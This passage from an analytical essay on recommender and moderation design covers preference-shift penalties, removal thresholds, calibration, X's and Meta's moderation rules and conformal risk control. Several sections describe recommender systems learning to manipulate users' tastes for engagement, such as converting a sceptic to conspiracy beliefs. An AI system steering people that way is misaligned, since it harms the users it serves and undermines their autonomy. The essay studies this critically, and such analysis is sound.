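⅓ × value by present preferences + ⅓ × value by initial preferences + ⅓ × value by natural preferences

In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders trained with and without this penalty. The short-sighted recommender in the table considered only the next choice.

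| Value of chosen items, judged by | Long-run, no penalty | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement by leading users to things they would not, on balance, have wanted at the start. The penalty largely prevented this. The paper describes the drop in engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which a company would hardly overlook.

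Those figures were calculated with perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When the researchers used a model learned from records instead, the penalised recommender still did far better on the three evaluations combined. But the learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommenders did, so a platform that relied on it would underestimate how much they were shifting people's tastes. The researchers also deliberately made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, so that recommenders would benefit from manipulation. The results therefore show that the penalty can work, but they don't measure how much manipulation occurs on real platforms.

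*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on influence instead of a penalty. One limits how far a person's preferences can diverge in total from how they would have developed under a baseline policy, and another limits how far they can shift in a single step. Both depend on the size of a change, not on whether it is good for the person, so they could stop a feed from helping someone out of an obsession with dieting as well as from drawing them into one.

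### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. In one example, a system can repeatedly show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it also makes him a believer, and every later exposure is worth 100.

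If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at that moment, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement come closest to this objective because they count each click when it happens.

Judging recommendations by Bob's *later* preferences gives the system even more licence to manipulate him. This standard is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. But once Bob is converted, he approves of everything that converted him, so a single exposure is enough to make converting him the best policy.

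Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep him a believer and draw him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system later might not help, since Bob would express the same preferences the system had preserved.

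Following a person's initial preferences can also lead to a change that the person will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he became.

That leaves *idealised* preferences, such as those Bob would have if he were well informed and free of bias. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly treated the considered self's preferences as the real ones. This standard works if the designer picks the right preferences, but if the designer gets them wrong, the system may treat a sincere change of mind as an error to correct. A system that follows idealised preferences, like one that follows initial preferences, can also recommend a life that the person comes to hate.

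Some of the other objectives try to avoid influence altogether. One rule allows the system to act only in ways that let Bob's preferences develop as they would have without it. This prevents the system from converting him, but also from helping him become better informed. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing. An objective that considers only the next moment does not remove the problem either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and erodes the user's trust later.

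Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy passes this test if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Tutoring would pass if pupils were glad of the lessons both before and after them. In Bob's case the sceptic and the believer disagree, so only inaction is certain to pass. It is also unclear what inaction means for a feed, which has to show something, so the designer has to choose a default, as with counterfactual harm.

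The mathematics cannot determine which changes are legitimate. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who hates their first opera and loves opera from then on, and many people would see nothing wrong with taking such a friend to the opera. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that designers need to understand why someone's answers have changed. Click logs rarely show whether a person has thought harder about the question, in which case the later answers deserve more weight, or is simply answering inconsistently.

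### What happened with real users

Experiments on real platforms show that feeds and behaviour influence each other, though not always in the way the models assume. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in which 28 celebrities recorded messages telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

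Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and people were still using the app more several weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and learned to show them more of these videos when they responded to the reminders. On this account, the system's estimate of these users' tastes changed, but their tastes may not have. A penalty on preference shifts would miss the problem, as would a test that ended with the campaign.

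*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* bears more directly on Chee and colleagues' assumptions. Its experiment covered 8 million users of an Indian video platform and gave 2 million of them randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones. Those 2 million saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which mostly attacked India's Muslim minority, and spent 35% less time on the platform. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts looked for posts the feed no longer showed them, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. People find such material elsewhere, as the model assumes.

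The experiment gives less support to the idea that people's tastes follow what they see. Users became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and their political attitudes afterwards were indistinguishable from those of the control group. The paper estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. If tastes are that hard to change, trying to steer them will achieve little. In Chee and colleagues' simulations, too, the gradient method's advantage shrank as users' inherent tastes became stronger. However, the experiment lasted only a month, which may be too short for tastes to change much.

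The experiment also casts doubt on random recommendations as a neutral standard for natural change. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 in a month with the random feed, compared with 10 in the control group. Random selection removed some of the protection that their past choices had given them.

Evidence on whether feed algorithms change political attitudes is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm did shift opinions. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more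 likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with, which may take much longer to shift, according to a summary from the University of St.Gallen.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the switch, so their chronological feeds still contained them. A chronological feed is therefore a poor guide to what someone would have wanted without the algorithm. To restore the earlier feed, the platform would have to remove accounts that the user chose to follow and may now value.

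## How likely must harm be before a system acts?

A ranking penalty can push a risky post down the feed by a little or a lot, but a removal system must either take the post down or leave it up. It usually compares the probability that the post is harmful, p, with a threshold, t, and removes the post if p is higher. Raising the threshold leaves up more harmful posts (false negatives) but takes down fewer harmless ones (false positives).

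### A threshold from two costs

If correct decisions cost nothing, removing a post has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p × cost of a false negative > (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

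The probability of harm required before a system acts depends only on how bad it is to intervene unnecessarily relative to failing to prevent harm. In the three-post example, the recipe (Post A) has a harm probability of 0.01, the extreme-fasting challenge (Post B) 0.20 and the recovery story (Post C) 0.05.

| Cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative | Threshold (t) | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
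| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 : 9 | 0.1 | B |
| 1 : 49 | 0.02 | B and C |

A designer who picks the last ratio is willing to remove up to 49 harmless posts to stop one harmful one. The recovery story is harmless, but that choice means removing it. The data cannot settle the ratio, a problem philosophers of science call inductive risk.

A single threshold also gives every false positive the same weight. Under the penalty formula, v − λp, a post's score falls below zero when p exceeds v/λ, so posts the user values more get a higher threshold. With λ = 4, the threshold would be 0.125 for the challenge and 0.075 for the recipe. A platform-wide removal rule usually doesn't account for these differences because it applies to everyone who might see the post.

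### Calibration

The rule works only if the classifier is well calibrated. Suppose that only 8% of the posts it scores at 0.20 are harmful. If removing a harmless post counts as a loss of 1 and leaving up a harmful one counts as a loss of 9, removing a post with this score has an expected loss of 0.92 and leaving it up has one of 0.72. The system removes it anyway, because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.1. A platform can correct this by having people label a random sample of posts in each score range and replacing each score with the share of sampled posts in its range that they labeled harmful.

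Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If one post in a thousand is harmful, a model that gives every post a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones.

A classifier can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for particular kinds of post. Suppose half of the posts scored at 0.20 are fasting challenges, of which 35% are harmful, and half are recovery stories, of which 5% are harmful. The average is 20%, so the classifier passes the calibration check. But a threshold of 0.1 would remove all of these recovery stories, while a classifier that scored them at 0.05 would leave them up.

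### Warning, demoting and removing

Platforms have milder options than removal, and each option needs its own threshold. The table gives invented costs for four actions.

| Action | Cost if the post is harmless | Cost if the post is harmful | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 10 | below 0.048 |
| Warn | 0.2 | 6 | 0.048 to 0.167 |
| Demote | 1 | 2 | 0.167 to 0.6 |
| Remove | 4 | 0 | above 0.6 |

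The same rule gives the threshold between two neighbouring actions when it is applied to the differences between them. Moving from a warning to demotion adds a loss of 0.8 if the post is harmless and prevents 4 more units of harm if it is harmful, so the threshold is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 0.167. With these values, the system leaves the recipe alone, puts a warning on the recovery story and demotes the fasting challenge.

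If removal were the only option, its threshold would be 4/(4 + 10) = 0.286, and the system would do nothing about any of the three posts. Adding the milder actions makes the system intervene more often but remove fewer posts, because demotion is adequate for posts with a probability of harm between 0.286 and 0.6. The result for users depends on whether the harms are weighted correctly. A designer who assumes that demotion does almost no harm, because the post is still technically available, will demote many harmless posts.

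### When harmful posts are rare

So few posts break rules that even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it flags one. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts (0.1%) violate a policy, and a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the harmless posts (its specificity). It would flag 900 violating posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong.

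| | Violating posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged posts break the policy, so the classifier's precision is 8.3%. Removing everything it flags would take down 9,990 harmless posts, or 11.1 for each violation, which is worthwhile only if a missed violation is more than 11.1 times as bad as a wrongful removal. To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, the classifier could flag only 100 harmless posts, which would take a specificity of 99.99%.

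Rarity also makes scores poorly calibrated, because engineers often train classifiers on data with a far higher share of violations than a real feed. If half of the training examples were violations, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a post in that data is a violation. In a feed where only 0.1% of posts are violations, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

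For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected nearly all the public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers of eight languages label a representative sample of 540,000. On average, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. No threshold on any classifier they tested gave both high precision and high sensitivity. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful, with swearing or aggression that did not target a protected group. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, flagged most of the hateful tweets but also many that were not hateful. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, so part of the difficulty is that the category is unclear.

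The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. By these averages, roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall, so human reviewers can use the scores to choose which tweets to check.

The cost rule can include human review as a third action. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 9, and a review costs 0.3 and always gets the right answer. Review then has the lowest expected cost for any post with a harm probability between 0.033 and 0.7. Both the fasting challenge and the recovery story would go to a reviewer, who would clear the story. Reviewing all 10,890 flagged posts in the table would cost 3,267, compared with 8,100 for leaving them up and 9,990 for removing them.

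Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, in which reviewers started with tweets that had high hate scores and many early reactions. With the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, the system prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hate. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue in English alone and 7.9% in all eight languages. They call this financially feasible because the UK can fine platforms up to 10% of their turnover. That is a generous standard for feasibility, since 7.9% of revenue is a lot for any company to spend on one kind of harm, and few companies expect the maximum fine.

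### X's rules for strangers and followed accounts

X applies different rules to the same post depending on whether the viewer follows its author. After ranking, a separate visibility system allows each post, puts it behind a warning or drops it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following the author removes 26 of the checks, so the software can drop a post for people who don't follow the author and still show it to those who do. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found that the code X published in January, before the August 2026 release, had a stricter safety level for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

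Some of the stricter checks use labels that X calls "high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and a high-recall spam classifier is meant to catch as much spam as possible, even if it produces more false positives. The cost rule can justify this for strangers' posts. If the system wrongly hides a stranger's post, the viewer gets another post in its place and probably never misses the first. If it wrongly hides a post from a followed account, the viewer loses something they asked for. Suppose the first mistake has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of 5, and missing a harmful post has a weight of 9 in either case. The threshold is then 1/10 = 0.1 for strangers' posts and 5/14 = 0.36 for posts from followed accounts. The fasting challenge, at 0.20, would reach only people who follow its author.

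X's *Our approach to recommendations* says that X tries not to recommend posts that automated systems have flagged but no person has yet reviewed, and acknowledges that some of these flags may be wrong. The posts remain available to followers and on the author's own page.

Following an account is one of the clearest choices a user makes on a platform, so this is a reasonable way to give weight to autonomy when setting a threshold. It works less well for some harms. Antipov reports that posts with malicious links may stay visible to followers while disappearing from recommendations. Someone who follows a friend has not agreed to receive a phishing link after a hacker takes over the friend's account. Following an account also does not reduce the harm its posts do to other people. The followers of an account that attacks a minority may be the readers most likely to act on its posts, which would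 be a reason for a lower threshold.

The arrangement can also hurt new authors more than well-known ones. A well-known author loses some new readers to a false positive, but a new author may have no way to find readers except through recommendations.

Reach affects some of X's other rules too. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital read the code that looks for coordinated spam in replies and found that it skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, with "low blast radius" given as the reason. This follows the logic of the cost rule, since a missed spam reply does less damage when few people see it, but it also gives people with small accounts less protection. The check needs at least two suspicious posts before it acts. A real exchange is evidence against spam, so it lowers p. The check drops the case if the person who started the thread has already replied to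 the suspected spammer, and in early December, according to Mick, X also stopped applying several automatic spam labels to replies that answer someone else's reply to the same user.

Because X's rules are public, outsiders can see what it checks for, but not how often it is wrong. onyxdigital notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The code counts how often X exempts government and high-reputation accounts from one of its labels, but onyxdigital found no published figure. Replies from these accounts can still get a ranking score of zero in some cases, and a tool that shows authors their labels would not reveal that.

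### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require much more confidence before removing content. Its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and for lesser ones it would usually wait for a user to report the post. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, called this a trade-off. Meta would "catch less bad stuff", he said in remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*, but it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

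Both parts of the policy make sense under the cost rule. Missing a severe violation does more harm, which lowers the threshold for acting, and a user's report is evidence that raises p. The drawback of waiting for a report is that somebody has to see the post first.

In the million-post example, suppose a higher threshold cuts sensitivity from 90% to 60% and the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1%. The system then wrongly flags 999 posts instead of 9,990, but misses 400 violations instead of 100. The higher threshold spares about 30 harmless posts for each additional violation it misses, so it is better unless a missed violation is more than about 30 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

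Meta has not published its thresholds or the sensitivity of its classifiers, but it has reported on its mistakes. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were wrong, and said the company had since halved its mistakes in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly mistakes there had fallen by more than 75%. The R Street Institute's *Meta’s bet on decentralized moderation could be working* called the first of these figures startling and attributed much of the improvement to the higher thresholds.

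A company can make fewer mistakes simply by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of wrong decisions had stayed the same, that drop alone would have more than halved the mistakes in this category. Social Media Today raised the same objection to Meta's figures.

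A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. Roughly one removal in ten is still a mistake. The rate was one or two in ten before the change, so the improvement could be large or hardly any. The number of mistakes also depends on factors other than thresholds. Meta switched off some faulty systems and improved others, while a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

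Precision covers only the posts Meta removes. For violating posts it misses, the company reports prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to violating content. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, except for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines the reports already mentioned with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
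|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | events in the world |

The reported figure has roughly tripled. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The trade-off Zuckerberg described therefore did occur, but changes in measurement make its size uncertain. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in 2026, after Meta began using large language models to find violations its other systems had missed. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do.

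The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta questioned these conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech in its own data was stable throughout 2025.

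Both could be right. Threats in comment threads get few views, so thousands more would barely change a percentage of all Facebook views, but each one matters to the person it names. The comparison cannot show that Meta's policy caused the increase, because a new president took office in the same month and political anger may have risen for other reasons.

Campaign groups also surveyed about 7,000 users, and UltraViolet, one of the groups, reported "stark evidence" of more harmful content since the change. According to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*, the survey covered people whom Meta's hate speech rules protect, and their average age was 50. The survey shows how the change felt to many of those most exposed to it, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much harmful content increased. GLAAD, another of the campaign groups, objected that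 nobody outside Meta can check the company's prevalence figures. That objection is sound, and it also applies to the figures on mistakes.

### Speakers who adapt to the filter

The cost rule treats posts as fixed, but people change what they write when they know what a filter will remove. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game in which the platform announces a filter and users respond. Each user has something they sincerely want to express. Moving towards a harmful trend gains them attention, but they lose more the further they move from their original message.

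In a one-dimensional example, a post's position, z, measures how extreme its dieting advice is, and x is the position the user sincerely holds. If the post gets through, the user's payoff is:

z − (z − x)²

Without a filter, everyone does best by posting something 0.5 more extreme than what they believe. The table shows what happens when the platform blocks everything above 0.6.

| Sincere position (x) | Post with no filter | Post with a filter at 0.6 |
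|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 (blocked) |

The first user is unaffected. The second still exaggerates, but less than before, so their post is closer to their real view. The third tones down a view that the filter would have blocked. The fourth would have to change so much that they prefer to post what they think and let the platform remove it.

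Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance between what people believe and what they post, counting only people whose sincere view the filter would allow. The filter cuts the second user's distortion from 0.25 to 0.09. The model also counts a user as restricted if the filter would block the post they would have made without it. By that standard, three of the four users here are restricted, though only one loses a post. With the filter at 1.3, only the fourth user would be restricted, but nobody's distortion would fall.

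The platform tries to reduce distortion as much as possible while restricting no more than a set share of users. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even for filters that add up weighted features of a post, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. They propose an approximation that replaces the limit with a penalty, but they tested it only on artificial data.

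Their practical advice is to put the boundary where many posts lie close to it, since those are the posts a filter can influence. But a small error in the classifier's scores would then change the outcome for many posts, a risk the model does not include.

The model also assumes that posts which pass the filter are milder. Ahmadi and colleagues mention that users manipulate hashtags and obscure key terms, but a fasting challenge is just as dangerous with a misspelt hashtag. Such disguises make calibration worse just below the threshold, because posts that score 0.09 now include some that would have scored 0.30 in plain language. X cites this kind of gaming as its reason for withholding the instructions it gives its AI classifiers, though it has published the surrounding code. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also prevents honest users from learning how to stay within the rules.

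### Error rates and individual rights

In *Governing Online Speech*, a 2021 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues for judging moderation by its pattern of errors. She rejects an older approach, which she calls "posts-as-trumps", that treats each post as a separate free-speech case. She would replace it with two principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality requires a platform to weigh speech against other interests and restrict it no more than its aim requires, which often means labeling a post instead of removing it. Probability requires a platform that makes millions of decisions a day to accept that many will be wrong, choose which kind of error it would rather make, and defend that choice in public.

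The cost-ratio threshold is one way to express Douek's two principles as a formula, though she does not offer one herself. Proportionality concerns the costs and the range of actions, and probability concerns p. Any threshold produces errors, however careful the platform, so a platform that sets one is choosing some errors over others even if it declines to discuss which it prefers.

The audit by Tonneau and colleagues shows an advantage of looking at the whole system. Five months after posting, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and the researchers found no sign that Twitter was more likely to remove violent hate than other hate. Appeals would not have revealed this, because they mostly come from people whose posts the platform removed. Proportionality also requires a platform to consider how severe the harm is when deciding whether to act.

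The obvious objection is that a system's overall accuracy does not justify violating an individual's rights. Douek's phrase alludes to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as trumps because they protect a person even when overriding them would benefit everyone else. A woman whose post about recovering from anorexia is wrongly removed still has a valid complaint, even if 91% of removals are correct. A small error rate can also mean a large number of mistakes. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in the third quarter of 2025, which could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

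One reply is that courts accept errors too. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The right to a fair trial guarantees a high standard of proof, a hearing and a chance to appeal, but not a correct verdict. A platform could offer versions of all three protections and still use thresholds.

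The comparison only partly supports Douek's argument. A court has to consider evidence about the particular defendant, and few people would accept a conviction based on how similar people usually behave. A classifier that scores a post's text at least relies on what its author wrote, but one that also uses the account's reputation or follower count relies partly on how other people have behaved.

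The objection is also strong where errors fall unevenly. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts by nine-tenths of users and 5.5% of harmless posts by the remaining tenth. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, which looks acceptable, but the smaller group's harmless posts are eleven times as likely to be flagged. Such differences are likely in practice, since Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed especially badly in non-European languages. A platform can respond by limiting the error rate for each group as well as overall. This treats fairness as a constraint that gains elsewhere cannot override, which brings something like a right back into the statistical approach.

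Appeals protect authors better than readers. An author who learns that a platform has removed a post can contest the decision, and a successful appeal reduces the harm of a false positive. Readers who would have found a recovery story helpful can't appeal its removal if they don't know the platform hid it.

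## Limits that users set for themselves

When a platform picks a threshold, it decides for its users how much risk is too much. It could instead let each user decide. If an adult asks for fewer fasting videos, filtering them is not paternalistic, because the adult has consented. Carrying out the request is harder than justifying it. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to see an unwanted post than to miss a wanted one, and few people could put a number on that. A platform that promises "no more than 2% unwanted posts" also has to keep that promise with a recommender that makes mistakes.

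### From a risk limit to a cut-off

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that can keep a recommender within such limits. It works with any recommender, however inaccurate, because it checks the recommender's output against data held back from training. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) applies it to feeds where people can flag unwanted items.

The user or the platform first chooses a risk limit, α, which is the largest average share of flagged items they will tolerate. The recommender then drops every item that scores below a cut-off, t. The score can be the item's predicted relevance or the predicted chance that the user will not flag it, so a higher t means a stricter feed. For each possible cut-off, the platform takes n people from the held-out data and works out what share of the resulting feed each of them flagged. It picks the lowest t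 for which:

(n × average flagged share + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The next user's flags are not yet known, so the extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which that user would flag everything.

In this invented example, the held-out data covers 99 people and α is 5%.

| Cut-off (t) | Average flagged share | Corrected share | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.9% | no |
| 0.4 | 6.0% | 6.9% | no |
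| 0.6 | 4.5% | 5.5% | no |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | 4.0% | yes |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 3.0% | yes |

The platform chooses 0.8, the least strict cut-off that passes. At 0.6 the average is below 5%, but with a sample of only 99 people, that could too easily be due to chance. With 9,999 people and the same average, the corrected share would be 4.51%, and the platform could use 0.6. A small sample also rules out very strict limits. With 99 people, the correction alone is 1%, so no cut-off can guarantee a share below 1%.

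The guarantee is that a new user will, on average, flag no more than α of their feed. This requires that the new user be like a random draw from the same population as the people in the data, and that the flagged share never rise as the cut-off gets stricter.

### Why a shorter feed can break the guarantee

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) warns that the method "can fail arbitrarily badly" when a stricter cut-off sometimes increases the risk. This can happen if the platform only removes items. De Toni and colleagues reason that removing items cannot raise the risk, which is true of the number of flagged items but not of their share.

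Suppose a feed contains the three posts from the earlier example. The extreme-fasting challenge has a value score of 0.50, the recovery story 0.40 and the recipe 0.30. The user would flag only the challenge. When the platform drops posts, it can either leave gaps or fill them with old videos that the user has watched and not flagged. We assume the old videos rank below all three posts.

| Cut-off (t) | Posts that remain | Flagged share with gaps | Flagged share with refilling |
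|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | challenge and story | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.45 | challenge | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.55 | none | 0 (empty feed) | 0 |

Without refilling, the stricter cut-offs remove the harmless posts first, and the flagged share rises to 100% before the feed empties. De Toni and colleagues prove that, for some data, only an empty feed can meet the limit. With refilling, a safe post replaces each dropped one, so the feed always has three items. The flagged share can then only stay the same or fall, which restores the condition that the guarantee requires.

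Refilling the feed with old videos works only if there are enough of them and the user will not flag them. It also requires using the same score to choose which posts to drop and to order the rest. If one model did the filtering and another the ordering, the guarantee might fail, because dropping a post could make room for a new post that the user flags. De Toni and colleagues, however, write that the guarantee would hold in that case.

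A platform that does not want to show old videos can accept a looser promise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that if the platform chooses among m possible cut-offs, the risk can exceed α by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). With 100 cut-offs, that expression is about 0.02 for 10,000 people and about 0.002 for a million. An overshoot of 0.02 would be tolerable for a limit of 20% but would make a limit of 1% meaningless.

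### What people flagged on Kuaishou

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on one month of records from 2022 from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. About 29% of the users in the data had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once, and the researchers kept only these people. Further filtering left 7,601 users, who had watched a median of 4,623 videos each.

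Even these users rarely flagged anything. About 60% flagged at most one video in 1,000, and 96% flagged at most one in 100. Many people probably just swipe past what they dislike, because both buttons take several taps to reach.

People tended either to skip a video almost at once or to watch it to the end, whether or not they flagged it, so a recommender that learned only from watch time would have trouble telling flagged videos from unflagged ones. Kuaishou also appears to have made limited use of the flags it received, since about 8% of these users saw a video again after flagging it.

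The experiment used 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, with feeds of 20 videos. The researchers tested four scoring models and compared removing videos with replacing them. In every case, the share of flagged videos fell by at least the target amount, even though one model filtered the videos and another ranked them.

When the researchers refilled feeds with any video that a user had seen and not flagged, the method missed its target because users flagged some of these videos the second time. They had mostly skipped those videos the first time, watching for half a second on average. The method met its targets again when the researchers reused only videos that the user had watched for a minimum time. Raising that minimum left fewer videos to refill with.

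Stricter limits also made the feeds worse. Removing videos sharply reduced a standard measure of ranking quality, while replacing them reduced it less. Both methods withheld some new videos that users would have liked. To eliminate unwanted videos completely, the system had to remove the entire feed or replace it with videos the user had already seen.

Two of the four models learned from flags as well as from positive reactions, and they needed more replacements than the other two. De Toni and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of flags. All these results come from past records, so they do not show whether people would put up with the repeats.

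### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average across users, so it may not protect the people with the worst feeds, who most need the limit. If nine people in ten flag nothing and the tenth flags 40% of their feed, the average is 4%, which satisfies a limit of 5%.

Letting people choose their own limit α does not solve this, because the platform still calibrates each cut-off on data from all users. People who choose a strict limit probably receive the most unwanted material, so their average exposure could exceed that limit even if the average across all users does not.

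The opposite problem appeared in the Kuaishou experiment. Frequent flaggers had a disproportionate influence on the shared cut-off, so people who rarely flagged lost more videos than necessary. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating on a single person's data when there is enough of it, but there seldom would be. A median user's 4,623 videos would fill 231 feeds of 20. The correction for 231 feeds is 1/232, or 0.43%, which is more than four times the share of videos that most of these users flagged.

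The method also assumes that posts and users' tastes will stay similar after calibration. If a fasting craze starts later, the old cut-off may let through too many posts about it until the platform recalibrates.

The method's most serious gap is that it counts only what people flag. Like X's negative weights, it does not protect people from harmful content they welcome. It also counts a flag on a dull video as much as a flag on one that brings back a trauma. The method supports autonomy by limiting unwanted content, but it reduces harm only as far as people recognise and report it.

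### A separate tolerance for each kind of content

A single limit on unwanted posts cannot separate a person who minds insults from one who minds violence. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* describes a system called PRISM that keeps a separate tolerance for each of ten features of hateful language, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. PRISM sets each new user's tolerances at the population median and adjusts them as the person flags comments or leaves them alone.

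If the user flags a comment whose severity is below their current tolerance, the tolerance falls:

new tolerance = (1 − r) × old tolerance + r × severity

If the user leaves alone a comment whose severity exceeds the tolerance by more than 0.1, the same formula raises the tolerance. The learning rate, r, starts at about 0.3 and falls to 0.1 after 100 ratings, so early feedback has the most effect.

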